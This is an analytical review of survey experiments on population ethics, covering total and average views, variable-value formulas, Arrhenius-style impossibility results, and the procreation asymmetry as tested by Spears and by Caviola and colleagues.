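If f(1,000) is set at 1, the value of 1,000@100 is 100, that of 100,000@90 is 90 × 1.43 ≈ 129, and that of 100,000@50 is 50 × 1.43 ≈ 71. The formula therefore predicts that people will choose the larger population when it is at +90 and the smaller one when the larger is at +50, as participants did. Its predictions for −90 and −50 are right too. It also fits the preference for 1,000@100 over a billion people at +50 if f(1 billion) is less than twice f(1,000).

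The formula fails in other studies. In Study 3a, participants preferred one billion blissful people to ten billion, which requires f to decrease from one billion to ten billion. They also preferred one billion unhappy people to ten billion, which requires f to increase over the same range, so no single function fits both preferences. Study 3d causes a similar problem, because f(2,000) must be more than about 1.05 times f(1,000) to favour the larger population at +90, but less than that to favour it at −90. Tarsney and Thomas also describe a more general version that could fit Study 3d by counting the difference between −95 and −100 as larger than the difference between +95 and +100, but it could not fit both preferences in Study 3a.

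Variable-value views have a philosophical problem too. In a large population f is almost flat, so the ranking depends almost entirely on the average and the sadistic conclusion returns. Tarsney and Thomas also consider people whom a choice doesn't affect, such as past generations or distant aliens. When this background population is large enough, a variable-value view counts a new life as an improvement only if it is above the background average. If that average is zero, the view ranks the remaining options as the total view does, and a large enough population of lives barely worth living again ranks best.

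Other philosophers conclude that every theory has some such cost. In 2000 Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no theory can avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions while meeting several other conditions that look hard to deny. Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, gives a short proof of a related result. If a theory avoids the sadistic conclusion and never lets tiny changes in welfare cause sudden jumps in value, then once a population contains one person at exactly zero welfare, adding a billion more at zero doesn't change its value. If making the existing happy people happier can also compensate for adding that one person, then the population with the extra billion can be at least as good as the original population of excellent lives. Most theories hold that sharing out all the welfare equally makes things no worse. After that sharing, everyone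 has a life barely worth living, and the population is still at least as good as the original.

Sakamoto shows that a theory can avoid both conclusions by denying that such compensation is always possible. His example adds two quantities. One rises with total welfare but has an upper limit, so vast numbers of people cannot outweigh everything else. The other is a kind of average that drops to zero if even one person's welfare is at zero or below. Under this formula, adding one neutral life to a paradise can make the world much worse. Sakamoto does not regard the formula as an acceptable solution, and he proves that no theory can meet slightly stronger requirements.

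In 2021 Stéphane Zuber and a large group of philosophers and economists published a joint statement arguing that a theory need not avoid the repugnant conclusion to be acceptable. If they are right, a survey in which most people rejected the conclusion would not refute the total view. It would still show that ordinary people, as well as philosophers, see a drawback in the view, though the averagist answers in Study 3d suggest that the same people would also see drawbacks in the alternatives.

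### Disagreement between people and within them

The anonymous economist who reviewed the paper objects to statements about what "people believe". The reviewer, as quoted by Reinstein, writes that an average of differing moral positions "does not represent any actual person's view". In Study 3c, the mean at 100,000@70 was close to 4, the midpoint of the scale, but the standard deviation was about 2.1. An even spread over all seven answers would have given 2.0. So most participants were not indifferent, and a ratio of 1.43 may describe nobody's trade-off. The data are public, so anyone could check how the answers were distributed.

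People may split like this because each of them is drawn to both views, rather than because some are totalists and others averagists. Knobe (2026) argues in *Conflicting Intuitions* that on long-standing philosophical questions, the conflict is mostly within each person. One of his examples is a ship whose owner replaces every plank over the years and then builds a second ship from the old planks. Participants who had to say which ship was the original split into two sizeable groups. When Vilius Dranseika let participants answer that it makes sense to say either, most chose that option. Knobe calls the evidence provisional, and his examples do not include population ethics.

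Some participants in Study 3d gave one kind of answer to the cases and the other kind to the abstract question, as Knobe's account would predict. Study 3c fits the account less well, because participants who leaned towards the total in one comparison tended to do so in the others (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of this consistency with a maximum of 1, was at least 0.90). Participants may have held different views from one another, or they may all have felt drawn both ways and each settled the conflict in the same way every time. The midpoint of the scale cannot separate these possibilities, because it meant "equally good", and participants had no way to say that each civilisation seemed better in a different respect. Offering that answer, as Dranseika did for the ship, would be a simple way to find out.

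## Experiments on creating a new person, and the procreation asymmetry

In Study 3d, participants' answers mixed their views of the extra people with their views of average happiness. Testing whether people value a new life for its own sake requires asking about one new person in a simpler scenario. The answer matters to philosophers because many of them say that common sense supports the procreation asymmetry.

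### Why the asymmetry is attractive and hard to justify

Broome describes a couple who stay childless because they expect their own lives to go better that way. Pettersson (2013) explains in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* that many people think the couple do nothing wrong. These people also think the happiness the child would have had gives the couple no moral reason to have the child, not even a slight one outweighed by the couple's own interests. But many would see a strong moral reason against conceiving a child who would live in misery.

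McMahan wrote in 1981 that this pattern agrees with common sense, and then argued against it. Twenty-seven years later, he still found it both compelling and "extraordinarily difficult to defend or justify". Spears (2019), who quotes both passages in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, notes that McMahan originally made the cautious claim that a happy life gives "no (or only a relatively weak)" reason to create it. Other philosophers have defended or attacked a strict version, on which a happy life gives no reason to create it.

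The intuition that creating a happy person is neutral faces a logical difficulty. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child at +50, or the same child at +90, with no effect on anyone else. If "neutral" means "equally good", having the child at either level is exactly as good as having no child. The two levels must then be equally good, although the child is much better off at +90. Broome, who argued along these lines, gave up the intuition. Someone who wants to keep it can say that creating the child is neither better nor worse than not creating it, yet not exactly as good either. They could also deny that the ranking of two outcomes stays the same whatever other options are available.

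It is also hard to explain why misery should count when happiness does not. Narveson argued that a miserable child can complain of having been created, whereas if we don't create a happy child, nobody exists to complain. Timothy Sprigge replied that, by the same reasoning, a happy child would have cause to be grateful. Caviola and colleagues describe a related approach, on which one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. If existing can be neither better nor worse for a person than never existing, then adding anybody is neutral, even someone wretched. The asymmetry therefore requires a further claim, that existing can be worse for a person than never existing but never better.

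Another possible objection to the asymmetry is that it gives a reason against having any child. Every life contains some pain, so there is always such a reason if pain counts against creating a life and pleasure counts for nothing. Pettersson adds that even if a couple's child would do well, some of the child's descendants probably would not, and the happiness of the others could not make up for it. Frick answers, as Aaron (2022) outlines in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, that the good things in a life can justify creating it without being reasons to create it. They do this by weakening the reasons that the bad things give against creating it.

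Frick traces the asymmetry to the idea that our reasons to make people well off are conditional on their existing. Promises are similar, in that we have a reason to keep the ones we make and a reason not to make one we know we will break, but no reason to make more just so that we can keep them.

Defences like this explain how the asymmetry could be true, but they may not persuade someone who doesn't already find it plausible. Aaron observes that several philosophers, including Melinda Roberts, take the asymmetry for granted because it is intuitive and then look for a theory that fits. Roberts wrote that further work defending it makes no sense unless we find it highly intuitive.

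### Asking about a couple's decision

Spears asked MTurk participants in the United States about a couple with two children who were undecided about having a third. In a first survey, participants read seven possible facts, such as that the child would be especially good at sports, and said whether each counted morally for having the child, against it, or not at all. The analysis used only two of these facts, that the child would have an especially happy life and that it would have an especially miserable one. In a second survey, other participants rated only these two facts on a nine-point scale.

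| Which fact participants counted as relevant | First survey (232 people) | Second survey (186 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only the child's misery (the strict asymmetry) | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Only the child's happiness | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Neither | 8.6% | 7.0% |

The strict asymmetry was so unusual that Spears could not statistically distinguish its share from that of people who thought neither fact mattered.

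In a later experiment, Spears told each of 426 participants that the child's life would certainly be at a particular level from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). The better the life, the more often participants counted it in favour of having the child, even among good lives. But Aaron reads Spears's graphs as showing that at most about 47% counted even a life at level 10 in favour of having the child. On Spears's fitted line, about 75% counted a life at level 0 against it. One possible reason for the lower support is that Spears had reworded the "irrelevant" answer to add that the fact might still matter to the couple for reasons unrelated to morality, which probably made that answer easier to choose. These results still don't suggest that most people accept the strict asymmetry, but they are consistent with McMahan's weaker version, on which happiness counts for less than misery.

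Aaron mainly objects that participants may have counted the child's happiness in favour for the wrong reason. The couple were undecided, perhaps because they feared that the child would be ill or unhappy, and learning that the child would be happy would remove that worry. Someone who accepts the strict asymmetry could find this relevant and, with only three answers available, would probably choose "in favour". The child's happiness might also dampen reasons against having it, in Frick's sense, or make its family happy. Religious participants might have had their own reasons for choosing this answer.

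Spears had already tested the point about the family in an experiment with 264 people, where telling participants that everyone else would be just as well off either way made no difference. Worry also does not easily explain why support rises from good lives to excellent ones, since a couple who know that their child will be at level 7 already have little to fear.

In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears (2022) asks whether something that takes so much philosophical sophistication to isolate is really a pre-theoretical intuition. This is a fair response to the point about dampening but a weaker one to the point about worry, because people need no philosophy to feel relieved that a child will be healthy and happy.

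### Adding one person to a world

Caviola and colleagues used scenarios without the undecided couple. In Study 2a, 157 participants imagined a world of a million people at level 0 and judged how much better or worse it would be with one more person in it. They judged adding a neutral person first, then someone at +100 and someone at -100 in random order. In Study 2b, 369 participants each judged adding either a happy or an unhappy person, and then a neutral one, to a world that was either empty or held 10 billion neutral people. The table shows the mean ratings on the 7-point scale, where 4 means "equally good".

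| World before the addition | Happy person added | Neutral person added | Unhappy person added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million neutral people (2a) | 5.06 | 4.23 | 3.08 |
| Nobody (2b) | 5.64 | 4.25 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion neutral people (2b) | 4.74 | 4.04 | 3.14 |

If participants had shared the intuition of neutrality, they would have rated creating a happy person at about 4 on average. All three means are well above that. They are also above the ratings for a neutral person, so they don't just reflect approval of adding another person. For the same reason, the ratings don't fit the strict asymmetry. In Study 2b, participants could answer that the question made no sense or that they didn't know, and fewer than 2% did. However, the means don't show how many individuals were neutral, and a mean of 4.74 could include many people who answered 4.

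A reader of Caviola's forum summary objected that it is very hard to get people to judge a new life apart from its effects on parents and society. Caviola replied that the pattern was the same in the empty world, where there is nobody else to affect. The size of the ratings supports this reply. If participants had been thinking about benefits to others, they should have rated adding a happy person higher in a world of 10 billion people than in an empty one, but they rated it lower.

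The results do not distinguish the total view from the average view, because everyone else was at 0 and adding a happy person therefore raised both the total and the average. Caviola and colleagues suggest that concern for the average explains the stronger reactions to the empty world, where the newcomer's happiness becomes the average. In a world of 10 billion neutral people, adding someone at +100 raises the average by only a hundred-millionth of a point. When the existing people were happier than the newcomers, as in Study 3d, participants mostly preferred not to add the newcomers.

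### Whether happiness and misery counted equally

Caviola and colleagues had predicted that adding an unhappy person would provoke a stronger reaction than adding a happy one. In Study 2a, participants rated adding a happy person 1.06 points above the scale's midpoint and adding an unhappy person 0.92 points below it. The difference in strength was not significant in Study 2a (p = .22) or Study 2b (p = .63), and the researchers concluded that the judgements were symmetrical.

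Finding no difference does not show that there is none, especially in modest samples. For the world of 10 billion, the published figures give a 95% confidence interval that runs from happiness counting for about 0.2 points more to misery counting for about 0.4 points more. Since both ratings were only about 0.8 points from the midpoint, misery could have counted for 50% more than happiness without the study detecting it. Reinstein reports that the anonymous economist who reviewed the paper also doubted its null results, because the samples may have been too small. The scale is also coarse, so someone who thinks misery is twice as bad as happiness is good might still answer 5 and 3 when the change concerns one person in a million.

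The neutral ratings suggest some asymmetry. When answers are measured from these ratings instead of from the midpoint, adding an unhappy person shifted them more than adding a happy person in every world: by 1.15 against 0.83 with a million people, 1.87 against 1.39 in the empty world, and 0.90 against 0.70 with 10 billion. Caviola and colleagues report that the symmetry remained when they controlled for the neutral rating. But their method appears to adjust for differences between participants in that rating, not for the average preference for adding people. In Study 2a, the test gives the same result with the control as without it. The studies are therefore good evidence that people value adding a happy person, but much weaker evidence that they value it exactly as much as they disvalue adding an unhappy one.

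Caviola and colleagues point out that people could think creating a happy person is exactly as good as creating an unhappy person is bad, and still hold that creating the unhappy person is forbidden while creating the happy one is admirable but optional. McMahan's asymmetry is about moral reasons, so Spears's surveys test it more directly than Studies 2a and 2b do. Neither Spears nor Caviola and colleagues asked what people are obliged to do.

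The push-button pilot comes closer to testing how people would act. Its median participant wanted a hundred happy people for each one who suffered. But the pilot also leaves open whether anyone has a reason to create happy people when no one would suffer.

### How much happiness makes a world worth having

In Study 1a, participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some always felt as if they were falling in love, and the rest as if they were being tortured. Participants said what share of the people would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The average answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Other participants said what share of the time in each person's life would have to be happy, and their answer was 75%.

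Participants may simply have thought that torture is more intense than love. In Study 1b, the researchers used the numbered scale and varied both intensities. The average shares required were:

| | Extreme suffering | Mild suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme happiness | 72% | 62% |
| Mild happiness | 82% | 65% |

Caviola and colleagues stress that all four figures are above 50%, but 50% is the break-even point only when the happiness and the suffering are equally strong. If mild happiness is +1 and extreme suffering is -100, as the scale suggests, the total is positive only when more than 99% of people are happy. Participants required only 82%, which in a world of 1,000 people gives a total of 820 × 1 − 180 × 100 = −17,180. When the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, just over 1% would have been enough, but they required 62%. Participants seem to have wanted a comfortable majority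 of happy people and adjusted it only modestly for intensity, which makes it hard to infer how much weight they gave to suffering.

In Study 1c, a cleaner test, the researchers made both happiness and suffering mild and told participants that anyone in this world would regard an hour of each as exactly neutral overall. On average, participants still required 62% of people to be happy, or 60% of each life. But the most common answer was 51%, which is what a totalist would say, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%. Only about 20% gave those answers in Study 1b, which asked about mild happiness and mild suffering without saying that they balanced out. Part of the demand for extra happiness therefore probably came from participants imagining suffering as more intense than happiness. The rest came from people who wanted more than an even balance anyway.

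### Two explanations of the mismatch

These answers fit badly with symmetrical judgements about adding people. If a happy addition is exactly as good as an unhappy one is bad, adding one of each to an empty world should make it neither better nor worse. Yet most participants in Study 1c wanted more happy people than unhappy ones before they would call a world worth having.

Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge the final state of a population differently from a change to it. On this account, people look for an acceptable balance of happiness and suffering when they judge a whole world, but consider only whether the new life is good or bad when they judge the addition of one person. The researchers see no inconsistency in holding both views, though someone who does must think that the value of a new person depends on who already exists. It also remains unclear why people should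 be more demanding when they judge a whole population.

In the passages that Reinstein quotes from *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, Bruers (2025) argues that the wording of Studies 1a to 1c may have created the asymmetry, and that the paper doesn't address this possibility. The researchers asked what share of happy people would make a world positive, but never what share would make it negative. Someone who calls a world good when at least 62% of its people are happy, bad when at least 62% are unhappy, and neither in between would weigh happiness and suffering equally but still answer 62% in Study 1c. Asking the reverse question would settle the matter, because if suffering really weighs more, a minority of unhappy people should be enough to make a world bad.

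Study 1b gives Bruers some support, since people who want a clear majority before committing would answer much as those participants did. But the wording of these questions can't explain the result of Study 3a, where participants reacted more strongly to the number of unhappy people than to the number of happy ones.

Bruers has only weak confidence in the results of Studies 2a and 2b as well, because people's views may depend on which populations they can choose from. They might hold the asymmetry more strongly if they saw that it could help them avoid a repugnant conclusion. Similarly, someone might see nothing wrong with the couple having a child at +50 when the only alternative is no child, but object when they could have a child at +90 instead. Roberts and Frick both defend theories that allow for this. Participants in Studies 2a and 2b only compared a world before and after one addition,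 so the researchers could not have detected whether other options changed their views.

In *Do People See a Problem in the Non-Identity Problem?*, Nasgowitz studied choices that affect which people will exist. Participants played versions of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide money, and judged short scenarios. Their choices fitted the view that moral responsibility doesn't depend on who is affected. The study doesn't test the asymmetry itself, but it counts against one possible source of the intuition of neutrality, the idea that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for some particular person.

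### What lay intuitions can show philosophers

In the exchange with Aaron, Spears uses survey answers to test the asymmetry's alleged intuitiveness, which Spears argues is all it has in its favour. If a quarter, a half or even three-quarters of people share the intuition, and small changes to a question can shift their answers, the intuition is too weak to overturn independently supported principles. The argument works best against philosophers who take the asymmetry for granted as common sense. It is less effective against Frick, who also offers an account of why the asymmetry would hold.

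Psychology can also help debunk an intuition by showing that it comes from an unreliable process. Spears borrows an argument from the psychologist Joshua Greene, who holds that gut reactions are trustworthy only for problems on which evolution, culture or personal experience has trained them. On this view, deliberate reasoning should count for more in choices about human population size, because such choices are new. Spears cites an order effect as evidence that reasoning undermines the asymmetry. Participants who saw the happy life before the miserable one were 12 percentage points less likely to count both as relevant, and this effect appeared mainly among people who did badly on three tricky arithmetic questions.

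But the appendix to Spears's paper reports that people in the first survey who did better at arithmetic were not generally more likely to count both facts, and that among those who saw the miserable life first, they were less likely to. In the later experiment, participants who did the arithmetic first gave somewhat more weight to how good the child's life would be, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .077). So far, this evidence is a weak basis for dismissing the asymmetry as a product of careless thinking.

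Caviola and colleagues are more cautious about drawing moral conclusions from these answers. They point to the mismatch between Studies 1a to 1c and Studies 2a and 2b, and to participants' willingness to add people in torment when this improved the average. They suggest that perhaps no theory is both consistent and intuitive. Inconsistent intuitions cannot all be right, but the inconsistency alone does not show which to give up. The reader who raised the objection about effects on others also doubted that philosophers should defer to people who have barely thought about these questions. That is a reasonable basis for discounting the participants' answers, but philosophers who do so cannot also cite common sense as evidence for the asymmetry.
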